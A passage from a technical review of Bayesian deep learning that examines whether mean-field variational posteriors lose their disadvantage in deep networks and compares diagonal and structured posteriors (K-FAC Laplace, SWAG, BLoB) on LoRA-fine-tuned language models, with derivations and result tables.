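- *True Posterior Hypothesis.* In a sufficiently deep and wide network, some mean-field distribution over the weights reproduces any given predictive distribution as closely as one likes.

Both hypotheses concern what independent weights can represent. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the family of approximate posteriors must contain a good one and the fitting procedure must also select it. Most of the proofs in this debate are about what the family contains, while the strongest objections to deep mean-field networks are about which member the fitting procedure selects.

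### Independent weights with correlated products

No diagonal covariance can reproduce the first section's two weights, which had variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Now add a hidden unit with no activation function, so that the network computes $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$. The effective weights are $vu_1$ and $vu_2$. Let $v$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ be independent with mean 1, and give $v$ a variance of 0.9 and the other two a variance of 0.053. Then

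$$\mathrm{Cov}(vu_1, vu_2) = \mathbb{E}[u_1]\,\mathbb{E}[u_2]\,\mathrm{Var}(v) = 0.9,$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(vu_1) = \mathrm{Var}(v)\mathrm{Var}(u_1) + \mathbb{E}[v]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u_1) + \mathbb{E}[u_1]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v) = 0.047 + 0.053 + 0.9 = 1.$$

The effective weights have exactly the required covariance because both contain the same random $v$. Their distribution is not Gaussian, but the variances of their sum and difference are correct.

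The same thing happens with whole matrices. Without activation functions, a network multiplies its weight matrices into a single *product matrix*. Suppose the factors are 2 by 2 matrices whose entries are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 1. The correlations between entries of the product are then:

| Matrices multiplied | Entries in the same row or column | Entries sharing neither |
|---|---|---|
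| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

In the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$, the top-left entry is $a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$ and the top-right entry is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. Both contain $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$, so they are correlated. The bottom-right entry, $a_{21}b_{12} + a_{22}b_{22}$, has no elements in common with the top-left one unless the product includes a third matrix. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with three or more matrices, every pair of entries can have a non-zero covariance.

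They do not claim that a product of mean-field matrices can produce every covariance, and for wide layers it has too few parameters to do so. Three 1,024 by 1,024 mean-field matrices have 6.3 million means and variances, whereas a full covariance over one such matrix has 550 billion distinct entries. Still, *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* uses such products in practice within a single layer.

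### Why a matrix variate Gaussian is a product of three matrices

The formula for sampling from an MVG, $W = M + U^{1/2}E\,V^{1/2}$, almost contains the proof. Set

$$A = U^{1/2}, \qquad B = E + A^{-1}MC^{-1}, \qquad C = V^{1/2}.$$

The entries of $B$ are independent with variance 1, $A$ and $C$ are fixed, and $ABC$ equals $W$. To check the covariance, stack the columns of the product into a vector, which gives $\mathrm{vec}(ABC) = (C^\top \otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(B)$. The covariance is therefore

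$$(C^\top \otimes A)(C \otimes A^\top) = C^\top C \otimes AA^\top = V \otimes U.$$

A linear network with MVG weights thus has the same distribution over predictions as a mean-field network with three times as many weight matrices.

However, VI could never select this mean-field network, because its fixed matrices have zero variance, which makes the KL divergence to a Gaussian prior infinite. With a little noise, the divergence is finite but still very large. If each entry of $A$ and $C$ has a standard deviation one hundredth of the prior's, it adds at least $\log 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 4.1$ nats to the KL term. For the 1,024 by 1,024 dense layer, $A$ and $C$ have 2.1 million entries, which add at least 8.6 million nats. By comparison, going from uniform guesses to perfect predictions on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images raises the log-likelihood by only $50{,}000 \times \log 10$, or about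 115,000 nats.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the construction as a lower bound on what products can express and do not suggest using it. Products in which every factor is random can also be correlated, as in the example with $v$, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and their KL divergence is finite. The result therefore shows that a deep mean-field network can imitate an MVG, but not that training will make it do so.

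### From linear networks to ReLU networks

A ReLU activation sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A leaky ReLU multiplies the negative values by a small constant instead. Networks with either activation are piecewise linear, so near any given input $x^*$, a sampled network is just a matrix. With three weight matrices it is

$$P_{x^*} = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal and hold the constants by which the activation function multiplies each hidden unit at $x^*$. Farquhar and colleagues call this the *local product matrix*. Sampling the weights many times gives it a distribution, and they prove that with three or more weight matrices and a leaky activation, all its entries can be correlated.

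The proof doesn't cover ordinary ReLUs, which could switch off a whole layer, so that the output no longer depends on the input. Such a shutdown seems to be rare. In a mean-field network trained on FashionMNIST, 48.5% of the units were active on average. Farquhar and colleagues took 100 weight samples for each of 10,000 test images, and a whole layer was off in only four of these million cases.

The activations can also give entries of the local product matrix distributions with several peaks. This happened for 12 of 20 randomly chosen entries in a leaky ReLU network, even though every individual weight was Gaussian, and for none of the entries examined in linear networks.

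Even a correlation of 0.001 would give a non-zero covariance, and the proof does not establish that the correlations match those of any particular posterior. The matrix also describes the network only around one input. Distant inputs generally have different local matrices, so the result does not determine how predictions in one region relate to those in another.

### Matching any predictive distribution

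The True Posterior Hypothesis has a more ambitious proof, for regression networks with two hidden layers. Let $F_x$ be the cumulative distribution function of the desired prediction at input $x$, and let $z$ be standard Gaussian noise with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. Then $\Phi(z)$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and

$$y = F_x^{-1}(\Phi(z))$$

has exactly the desired distribution. The network imitates this formula. Its first layer copies the input almost without noise and uses one extra unit to produce $z$. The remaining layers approximate the function of $x$ and $z$, which a wide enough hidden layer can do to any accuracy. In the NeurIPS version by Farquhar and colleagues, the result covers inputs from a bounded, closed region.

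One noisy unit supplies all the uncertainty here, and nearly every other weight has to be almost fixed. Farquhar and colleagues list four limits themselves:

- The network may have to be arbitrarily wide.
- The weight variances have to shrink as the approximation improves. Like the extra width, this can make the ELBO very low.
- It may be hard to find a prior over weights that corresponds to the desired prior over functions.
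- The distribution with the best ELBO over weights need not be the best one over functions.

They conclude that the result does not show that VI will find such a posterior.

The construction also gets the relation between outputs at different inputs wrong. All inputs share the same $z$, so a higher $z$ raises the output everywhere and two sampled functions never cross. This doesn't affect NLL or ECE, which score each input separately, but it would cause errors in methods that use joint predictions, such as some forms of active learning. Foong and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their result for two hidden layers, which covers only the mean and variance at each input.

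The last step of the proof looks wrong as written. Farquhar and colleagues first show that the network's cumulative distribution function is close to the desired one, then conclude that the probability densities are close too. But the textbook theorem they cite assumes that the derivatives, which here are the densities, converge. For example, the density $1 + \cos(2\pi ny)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 oscillates between 0 and 2 for every $n$, but at $n = 100$ its cumulative distribution function is within 0.002 of the uniform one. A repair would need a network that also matches the slope of $F_x^{-1}$. Without it, the proof still supports a weaker claim about cumulative distributions, which is enough for most of the argument. The conference's meta-reviewer had asked for the theorems to be checked for rigour and renamed "propositions".

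### Sampling the posterior at different depths

Farquhar and colleagues then tested whether the posteriors of deep networks have strong correlations. They used HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights and one to ten hidden layers, with narrower layers in the deeper networks. The task, *two moons*, was to separate two interlocking crescents of points using 500 training examples.

For each network they collected 1,000 weight samples and repeated this 20 times. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and kept the largest component, since a single Gaussian can match only one peak. They then compared that component's full covariance with the diagonal covariance that mean-field VI would choose for it. They measured the KL divergence between the two Gaussians and how much further the diagonal Gaussian was from the samples than the full-covariance one in Wasserstein distance. This distance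 measures how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into another.

Both gaps were large with one hidden layer and shrank quickly with depth. OATML's blog post *Is Mean-field Good Enough for Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks?* describes the paper's Wasserstein gap as very small by about four layers. The pattern was the same for ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear networks.

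This evidence is weaker than it looks because every HMC chain started from the solution of a mean-field VI run, and so explored a region already chosen to suit independent weights. Starting there is reasonable for showing that one such region exists, which is all Farquhar and colleagues claim, but the result doesn't refute MacKay's view that weights in the posterior are generally strongly correlated.

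There are also too few samples to estimate the covariance. With 1,000 weights and at most 1,000 samples, each weight in the sample is almost an exact linear function of the others, whatever the true posterior looks like. The chart of KL divergences reaches $6 \times 10^{10}$ nats. Even a divergence of $10^{10}$ nats would mean that the average weight's variance is about 20 million times its variance given the other weights, which is hardly plausible with 500 training points.

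The Wasserstein distance doesn't require a matrix inverse, but it depends on scale. If samples from deeper networks spread less, the distance falls even when the correlations stay the same. Poor sampling could also contribute to the fall, since the accuracy of the sampled ReLU networks dropped from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten. But poor sampling is probably not the whole explanation, because a leaky ReLU network showed the same trend and stayed above 98% accuracy throughout.

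Farquhar returned to the question with a much larger network in a thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), using HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released in 2021. The samples covered ResNet-20 on CIFAR images and a recurrent network on film reviews. The recurrent network's covariances were mostly diagonal, as were those of ResNet-20's early layers. ResNet-20's middle and later layers had more correlations, which one would not expect if depth removed them.

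The thesis warns that these correlations could be estimation errors. Each CIFAR-100 chain has only 150 samples, so two independent weights would typically have a sample correlation of about 0.08. The analysis also left out every layer with more than 1,000 parameters. In a standard ResNet-20, which has at least 16 channels, a 3 by 3 convolution between hidden layers has at least 2,304 weights. Most of the remaining layers must therefore have held normalisation parameters and biases, so the analysis provides little evidence about the convolutions.

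### Predictions at different depths

If deep networks don't need weight correlations, a structured posterior should lose its advantage over a diagonal one as layers are added. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the Iris data (150 flowers from three species). They trained networks with one to four hidden layers of four units, using VI with either a full or a diagonal covariance for each layer. The full covariance had a lower test NLL with one hidden layer, and the two covariances were about equal in deeper networks.

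The experiment had to be tiny because full-covariance VI is unstable. Many runs still failed, and Farquhar and colleagues kept only the best 10 of 100. The test set had 50 flowers, so a single flower whose true species was given a probability of 0.01 would add 0.09 to the NLL, which is about as much as the networks' entire NLL. The full covariance is also harder to optimise, so worse training may explain why it lost its lead in deeper networks.

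Farquhar and colleagues also compared SWAG with SWAG-Diag on CIFAR-100, using residual networks from 2 to 38 layers deep and ten random seeds. They saw no difference in NLL or accuracy at any depth. But they expect correlations to stop mattering at two hidden layers, and every network had more than that, so the experiment had no shallow network for comparison. Maddox and colleagues had found an NLL gap of 0.024 on a deeper network of the same type, which would be hard to see on this experiment's chart, where NLL runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. Farquhar and colleagues write that SWAG's distributions "cannot carry too much weight" as evidence about the posterior.

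### A misprint in the ImageNet table

For large networks, Farquhar and colleagues rely on a table of published ImageNet results, from which they conclude that SWAG-Diag is marginally more accurate than SWAG but marginally worse in NLL and ECE. The accuracy lead comes from a misprint. The table lists SWAG-Diag's accuracy on ResNet-152 as 80.0%, but Maddox and colleagues reported 78.96%, slightly below SWAG's 79.08%. On DenseNet-161 the two methods had the same accuracy.

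The error appears in the NeurIPS version, the preprint and the fuller table in the preprint's appendix, and the 2022 thesis repeats it. OATML's blog post says of the same comparison that accuracy seems slightly better for the diagonal methods. With the correct figure, SWAG is at least as good as SWAG-Diag on every measure for both networks.

The low-rank term more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE) on both networks. VOGN's win over noisy K-FAC is the table's only remaining case where a diagonal method does better, and Osawa and colleagues had tuned noisy K-FAC far less than VOGN.

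### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Foong and colleagues studied a failure that ordinary test sets may not reveal. If the training data form two separate clusters, a network should be less certain between them than near them. They prove that a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLUs often cannot be. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin, and a point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than either. Then

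$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \leq \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)].$$

If the variance is 0.01 at both clusters, it is at most 0.02 in the gap, however wide the gap is. The same bound holds on lines that cross a plane $x_d = 0$ at a right angle.

Part of the proof is short. Once the first-layer weights are known, the variance of the output is

$$\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b),$$

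where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ its output weight and $b$ the output bias. A squared ReLU is a convex function of $x$, so the sum cannot bulge upwards in the middle. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so make a bulge possible. The uncertainty in the first-layer weights needs a separate bound. A better optimiser or prior cannot remove the limit, because it applies to every diagonal Gaussian.

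The exact posterior does not have this limit. Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 hidden units on two clusters of points. Predictions from HMC were much more uncertain between the clusters than near them, as were those from the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. Predictions from mean-field VI had the same uncertainty in both places.

Foong and colleagues prove that this restriction disappears with two hidden layers, where a mean-field network can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions. They also fitted such a network directly to a target variance with a bulge. But when they trained deeper networks by maximising the ELBO, similar failures could persist. In their account, depth improves the approximating family but does not ensure that VI finds a good member of it.

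Farquhar and colleagues reply that the theorem has little bearing on large image classifiers. It covers a network's numerical outputs rather than its choice of class, and only along certain lines in input space. It also weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows, because the bound for a general point adds up the variances at the corners of a box around it, and a ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners. They also note that the largest experiment by Foong and colleagues had 55 training points and four layers of 50 units.

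As a counterexample, they trained a mean-field network with three hidden layers of 100 units on two clusters of 750 points each. The network was noticeably less certain in the gap between the clusters, though the increase in uncertainty was smaller than with HMC. However, they tried a range of temperatures and used 65 instead of the standard 1, which changes the balance between the data and the prior. The example therefore shows that training can produce such a network, but not that training with the standard ELBO does.

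Ober and Aitchison ran a similar test with the standard ELBO and two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The 40 training inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. The mean-field posterior fitted the data but had unreasonable error bars in the gap, as did the posterior from local inducing points, which treats the layers as independent. Global inducing points came closest to HMC. The methods in earlier sections that give each layer its own covariance, including MVGs and K-FAC, might therefore have the same problem as diagonal ones.

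### Wide networks that ignore the data

The approximation results may need very wide networks, and width can make mean-field VI worse. Suppose the output is the sum of $d$ weights, each with prior variance $1/d$, so the sum has prior variance 1 at any width. If the training data determine the sum with a precision of 100, its exact posterior variance is $1/(1 + 100)$. Each weight has a precision of $d + 100$ when the others are known, so mean-field VI gives the sum a variance of $d/(d+100)$, which approaches the prior variance of 1 as $d$ grows.

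| Weights | Exact variance of the sum | Mean-field variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 weights, the diagonal approximation leaves the sum almost as uncertain as it was before any data. This happens because of an invariance, since the weights can move in $d - 1$ directions without changing the sum. The exact posterior keeps the prior's variance in those directions and narrows only the remaining one. A diagonal Gaussian can narrow the sum only by narrowing every weight, and each narrowed weight increases the KL term. In 2022, Kurle and colleagues based an objection to mean-field VI on such invariances.

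The mean of the sum still fits the data in this example. Coker and colleagues proved a stronger result in the same year, summarised in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sheinkman and Wade, 2025). If a network's activation function is odd up to a constant, as the sigmoid is, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior approach those of the prior as the network gets wider. The training data eventually have almost no effect on the predictions.

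Sheinkman and Wade reproduced the effect on 500 noisy observations of the curve $x^2\sin(10x)$. With one hidden layer of 1,000 or 2,000 sigmoid units, mean-field VI failed to fit the curve and returned to the prior. Neither HMC nor mean-field VI with ReLUs, which are not odd functions, failed in this way. A full covariance would avoid the problem, but Sheinkman and Wade estimate that it would make VI take at least a hundred times as long as HMC on wide networks.

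These results show that a mean-field distribution that maximizes the ELBO can be very poor, at least for some activation functions. They do not contradict the universality proofs, because good mean-field distributions still exist for wide networks.

### What happens as layers are added

Ober and Aitchison tested depth in linear networks, where the product-matrix argument is strongest. They generated 1,000 training examples from a linear model with five inputs. Deeper and wider linear networks could represent the same function, but the ELBO fell rapidly with depth and width for both mean-field VI and local inducing points. With global inducing points in the last layer, the ELBO fell much more slowly with depth and improved with width.

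This is evidence against the idea that a mean-field posterior becomes more accurate with depth, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment a better ELBO did not always bring better predictions.

The ELBO matters in itself when it is used to choose the prior. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (Ober, 2022) gives an example from linear regression with 12 features. VI with a full covariance recovered the correct prior standard deviation of 0.155, while mean-field VI gave 0.092. Farquhar and colleagues assume that only the predictions matter, which leaves out this use of a posterior.

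Sheinkman and Wade's results are more favourable to depth. They trained networks with one to six hidden layers of 20 units on the same curve. With ReLUs, the error of mean-field VI generally fell as they added layers, and its intervals contained the true values more often. With sigmoids the trend was similar, except for a sharp drop in quality at five layers. HMC did not improve with depth, and its intervals were often too narrow, probably because it explored the posterior poorly. But the deeper networks also had more weights, and the comparison included no structured posterior.

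*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* recommends using extra computation for a larger model with a simple posterior instead of a richer covariance. None of these experiments compared a shallow network with a structured covariance to a deeper mean-field network given the same training time, which is the comparison needed to test that advice.

In the thesis, Farquhar also concedes that mean-field VI is rarely used in practice because its results are poor, but attributes this to sampling noise rather than the missing correlations. Samples from a Gaussian over $D$ weights with standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly all lie about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean. For a 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input and output channels, that distance is $192\sigma$, and samples so far apart give noisy gradients. Farquhar instead proposes the *radial* posterior, which samples a random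 direction and a distance from the mean that doesn't grow with $D$.

In Farquhar's experiments on detecting eye disease from photographs, the radial posterior was more accurate and better calibrated than mean-field VI. Later work by others found the opposite. Farquhar suggests several possible reasons, including years of tuning for mean-field VI and an unintended bias towards the new method in the original experiments.

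## Structured posteriors in fine-tuned language models

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on a small data set, often for a single task, and tends to make the model overconfident. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) fine-tunes so few weights that a structured covariance over them takes little memory. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison of structured and diagonal covariances on such weights. K-FAC clearly beat a diagonal covariance when the width of the prior was chosen using training data, but the advantage almost vanished when it was chosen using validation data.

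### A posterior over two thin matrices

LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, then at rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Together they have $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ trained weights, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W_0$. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, by adding a $B$ and $A$ pair to each of two matrices in all 32 attention layers and to the output layer. This adds about 4.5 million trained weights, though they report roughly 6 million.

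*Laplace-LoRA* fits a K-FAC Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights $A$ and $B$ after ordinary fine-tuning, treating them as two separate layers. $A$ has 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs, so its input factor is 4,096 by 4,096 and its output-gradient factor is 8 by 8. For $B$ the sizes are reversed. Each large factor has as many entries as the frozen matrix $W_0$, so storing both would take 512 times as many numbers as the LoRA weights.

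Yang and colleagues therefore approximate each large factor by $CC^\top$, where $C$ is 4,096 by 10. They never form the large matrix. Each new input or gradient vector becomes an eleventh column of $C$, and a singular value decomposition then reduces $C$ to its ten strongest directions. If the small factor is $LL^\top$ and the prior precision is $\delta$, the posterior precision for $A$ or $B$ is

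$$P = (L \otimes C)(L \otimes C)^\top + \delta I.$$

This is a low-rank plus diagonal precision like SLANG's, with $8 \times 10 = 80$ columns, so inverting it requires inverting only an 80 by 80 matrix. Laplace-LoRA includes the prior exactly, without split damping, but unlike SLANG it does not compensate for the directions it discards. All but 80 of the 32,768 directions in each thin matrix keep the prior's full variance, even if the data determine some of them.

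The table gives the size of each covariance for the example layer, excluding the means.

| Covariance | Numbers | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, $A$ only | 32,768 | 0.13 MB |
| Diagonal, $A$ and $B$ | 65,536 | 0.26 MB |
| K-FAC, compressed to rank 10 | 82,048 | 0.33 MB |
| SWAG, 10 directions | 720,896 | 2.9 MB |
| K-FAC, uncompressed | 33.6 million | 134 MB |
| Full covariance of $A$ and $B$ | 4.3 billion | 17 GB |

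Compressed K-FAC takes only 25% more memory than a diagonal approximation here, whereas in the example convolution it took nine times as much. Yang and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA increased fine-tuning memory by 1% to 4% and time by 2% to 14%. They estimated the factors ten times per run, so estimating them only once, at the end, would add about a tenth as much time.

Prediction is slower with Laplace-LoRA because it uses linearised prediction, which needs the derivatives of every output for every test question. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) objects to this and to the memory that Kronecker factors take. The measured overhead is too small to support the objection about memory, but the one about derivatives is serious. A question with four possible answers needs four sets of derivatives, while free text would need one for each of the 32,000 tokens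 in the model's vocabulary. A diagonal Laplace approximation with linearised prediction has the same problem.

### Diagonal and K-FAC on the same fine-tuned weights

Yang and colleagues tested six question-answering tasks, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. They first chose the prior precision from the training data, by maximising the marginal likelihood:

| Task | NLL, trained weights | NLL, diagonal | NLL, K-FAC | ECE, trained weights | ECE, diagonal | ECE, K-FAC |
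|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 3.15 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.312 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| ARC, challenge | 3.28 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.310 | 0.183 | 0.074 |
| ARC, easy | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.134 | 0.166 | 0.054 |
| Winogrande, medium | 1.51 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.230 | 0.066 | 0.074 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.161 | 0.172 | 0.064 |
| BoolQ | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.040 | 0.170 | 0.021 |

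K-FAC had better NLL and ECE than the diagonal approximation on five of the six tasks. It changed accuracy by at most one point, while the diagonal approximation lost 3.1 points on the harder ARC questions and 1.9 on the easier ones. The diagonal posterior was probably too wide. On BoolQ, it left accuracy at 86.1% but raised ECE from 0.040 to 0.170, as one would expect if it had made a slightly overconfident model badly underconfident.

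Yang and colleagues then held out a fifth of the training data and chose the prior precision with the lowest NLL on that held-out data. Both covariances again used the same fine-tuned weights. The table gives the test NLL.

| Task | Trained weights | Temperature scaling | Diagonal | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ARC, challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
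| ARC, easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Immer and colleagues' experiments did not settle whether a diagonal posterior with a freely tuned scale would match a structured one. Here, where the trained weights stay fixed while the prior changes, it does, and the two covariances never differ by more than 0.01.

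Yang and colleagues conclude from the first set of results that modelling correlations with K-FAC is important. The second set supports a narrower claim, that correlations help to choose the posterior's scale from the training data alone. That is still useful when data are scarce, since the alternative is to hold out a fifth of them for validation. But temperature scaling, which needs the same validation data, comes within 0.05 of both posteriors on every task.

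K-FAC's advantage over the diagonal approximation also varies between models when the prior is chosen from the training data. On six text-classification tasks, K-FAC had a lower NLL than the diagonal on five with RoBERTa-large, but on only three with the smaller RoBERTa-base. K-FAC can also worsen calibration. With Mistral-7B, it raised the ECE on the easier ARC questions from 0.085 to 0.216, although it lowered the NLL.

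The diagonal version might do worse on unfamiliar data, where SWAG's advantage over SWAG-Diag grew in the image experiments. Yang and colleagues tested only K-FAC on unfamiliar data. With the prior tuned on validation data, a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA had an NLL within 0.05 of temperature scaling's on questions about computer science, engineering, law and health.

Treating only the last layer as random, the default that Daxberger and colleagues recommend, worked poorly when the prior was chosen using the training data. On the medium Winogrande task, its NLL was 1.45, against 0.63 for K-FAC over all the LoRA weights. Almost all the uncertainty in the full posterior's outputs came from earlier layers. When the prior was chosen using a validation set instead, the NLL gap shrank to 0.01.

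### SWAG with and without correlated directions

Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) fitted SWAG to the LoRA weights of LLaMA2-7B in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They averaged predictions over 15 samples and compared them with those from dropout and an ensemble of five fine-tuned models. MultiSWAG also used five models. The table gives the NLL.

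| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Dropout | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.20 |
| Ensemble | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| Averaged weights (SWA) | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

SWAG's NLL was better than dropout's on three tasks and better than the ensemble's on two. Weight averaging improved accuracy by 0.8 to 5.7 points but made the NLL much worse, whereas on image classifiers it had improved both. Sampling from the Gaussian reversed most of the increase in NLL. SWAG was worse than the trained weights at detecting unfamiliar questions on all four test sets, while the ensemble was better on three.

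Onal and colleagues list Yang and colleagues' K-FAC results beside their own, but the two groups' fine-tuned models differed too much for a fair comparison of the methods. Before either group fitted a posterior, the NLL on the harder ARC questions was 1.14 in one study and 3.28 in the other.

Their main results do not include SWAG-Diag. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison for RoBERTa-large on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (judging whether two sentences mean the same). All rows use LoRA at rank 8.

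| Posterior | CoLA: NLL | ECE | MRPC: NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 0.933 | 0.125 | 0.727 | 0.086 |
| SWAG-Diag | 0.773 | 0.122 | 0.759 | 0.094 |
| SWAG, 2 directions | 0.384 | 0.078 | 0.331 | 0.056 |
| SWAG, 5 directions | 0.364 | 0.051 | 0.283 | 0.040 |
| SWAG, 10 directions | 0.351 | 0.037 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| SWAG, 20 directions | 0.360 | 0.032 | 0.314 | 0.053 |

With two correlated directions, SWAG's NLL was at most half of SWAG-Diag's, a far larger gap than on ImageNet, and directions beyond the fifth added little. SWAG-Diag stores 1.6 million numbers for this model, compared with 3.1 million for SWAG with two directions and 5.5 million with five. But Dubovik and colleagues did not tune the width of each covariance separately, and such tuning closed the gap between diagonal and K-FAC Laplace. If they also kept SWAG's factor of one half in SWAG-Diag, the diagonal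 version had only half the variance it should have. A wider SWAG-Diag might therefore recover much of the difference.

The gap was smaller on CoLA when Dubovik and colleagues trained fewer weights. They set $W = W_0 + ARB$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices computed from $W_0$ and only the small square matrix $R$ is trained. With a 16 by 16 $R$, using five directions lowered the NLL from 0.396 to 0.354. Dubovik and colleagues suggest that the projection disentangles the weights. The number of weights may also matter, since a diagonal covariance spreads its variance over every direction and there are now far fewer directions.

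A small core also solves K-FAC's problem with large factors. Both factors of an $r \times r$ core are $r \times r$, so K-FAC needs $2r^2$ numbers, twice as many as a diagonal. (The paper's text gives the growth as $r^4$, which is the size of a full covariance, but its parameter counts match $2r^2$.) On LLaMA2-7B with 64 by 64 cores and the prior chosen by marginal likelihood, the two Laplace approximations compare as follows:

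| Task | NLL, diagonal | NLL, K-FAC | ECE, diagonal | ECE, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy | 0.572 | 0.531 | 0.133 | 0.074 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.092 | 0.064 |

K-FAC was better calibrated on both tasks but had a better NLL on only one. With 32 by 32 cores, the diagonal approximation did slightly better on both measures on OpenBookQA. Dubovik and colleagues used different software for the two covariances, which could explain some of the small differences. The fitting method affected NLL more than the covariance structure did. SWAG with five directions, on cores of the same size, had an NLL of 0.60 on the easier ARC questions and 0.74 on OpenBookQA, worse than either Laplace approximation.

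### Diagonal over the adapters, correlated over the full weights

A diagonal covariance over LoRA weights does not make the weights of the layer independent. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, use VI to fit an independent Gaussian to each entry of $A$ during fine-tuning, while $B$ has a single trained value for each entry. If $\Omega_{kj}$ is the standard deviation of $A_{kj}$, two weights of the full matrix that leave the same input unit $j$ have covariance

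$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij}, W_{lj}) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} B_{ik}B_{lk}\,\Omega_{kj}^2.$$

In BLoB, weights that leave the same input unit covary because they contain the same random entries of $A$. Weights that leave different input units share no random entries, so they are independent. BLoB therefore cannot represent the correlation of 0.9 between the first section's two weights, which multiply different inputs and feed the same output. At rank 8, the 4,096 weights leaving each input unit can also vary in only eight directions.

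Wang and colleagues kept $B$ free of noise for practical reasons. LoRA starts with $B$ at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, and noise in both matrices would make the early gradients so erratic that training would need an impractical number of samples. Keeping $B$ deterministic also halves the extra memory. They report that BLoB gives better generalisation and uncertainty estimates than earlier methods. However, BLoB differs from Laplace-LoRA in when it fits the posterior and which matrices are random, as well as in its covariance.

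*Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON* (2024) and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) replace the AdamW optimiser with IVON and fit a diagonal Gaussian to both $A$ and $B$, rather than to only one of them. The second paper describes the overhead as almost nothing with one weight sample per step. The full weight matrix then contains a product of two random matrices, so weights can covary if they share an input or output unit, as in Farquhar and colleagues' argument about depth.

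ScalaBL, the method from *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, has even fewer random parameters. *BaRA* (2026) describes ScalaBL's update as $BEA$, where only the scaling matrix $E$ is random. Every weight in the layer depends on $E$, so any two can covary.

For variational training, there appears to be no controlled comparison of diagonal and structured covariances over the same LoRA weights. Such a comparison would need the same optimiser and random matrices for both posteriors, with each posterior's width tuned separately. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) shows that training a structured posterior is feasible on larger models. It trains a Kronecker-factored variational posterior on models of up to 30 billion weights and reports better NLL than ordinary LoRA, with the largest calibration gains on data unlike the training set. Layers are independent in this posterior, as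 in Laplace-LoRA.

*Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies K-FAC to a fixed checkpoint of a diffusion language model, without first fine-tuning LoRA adapters.
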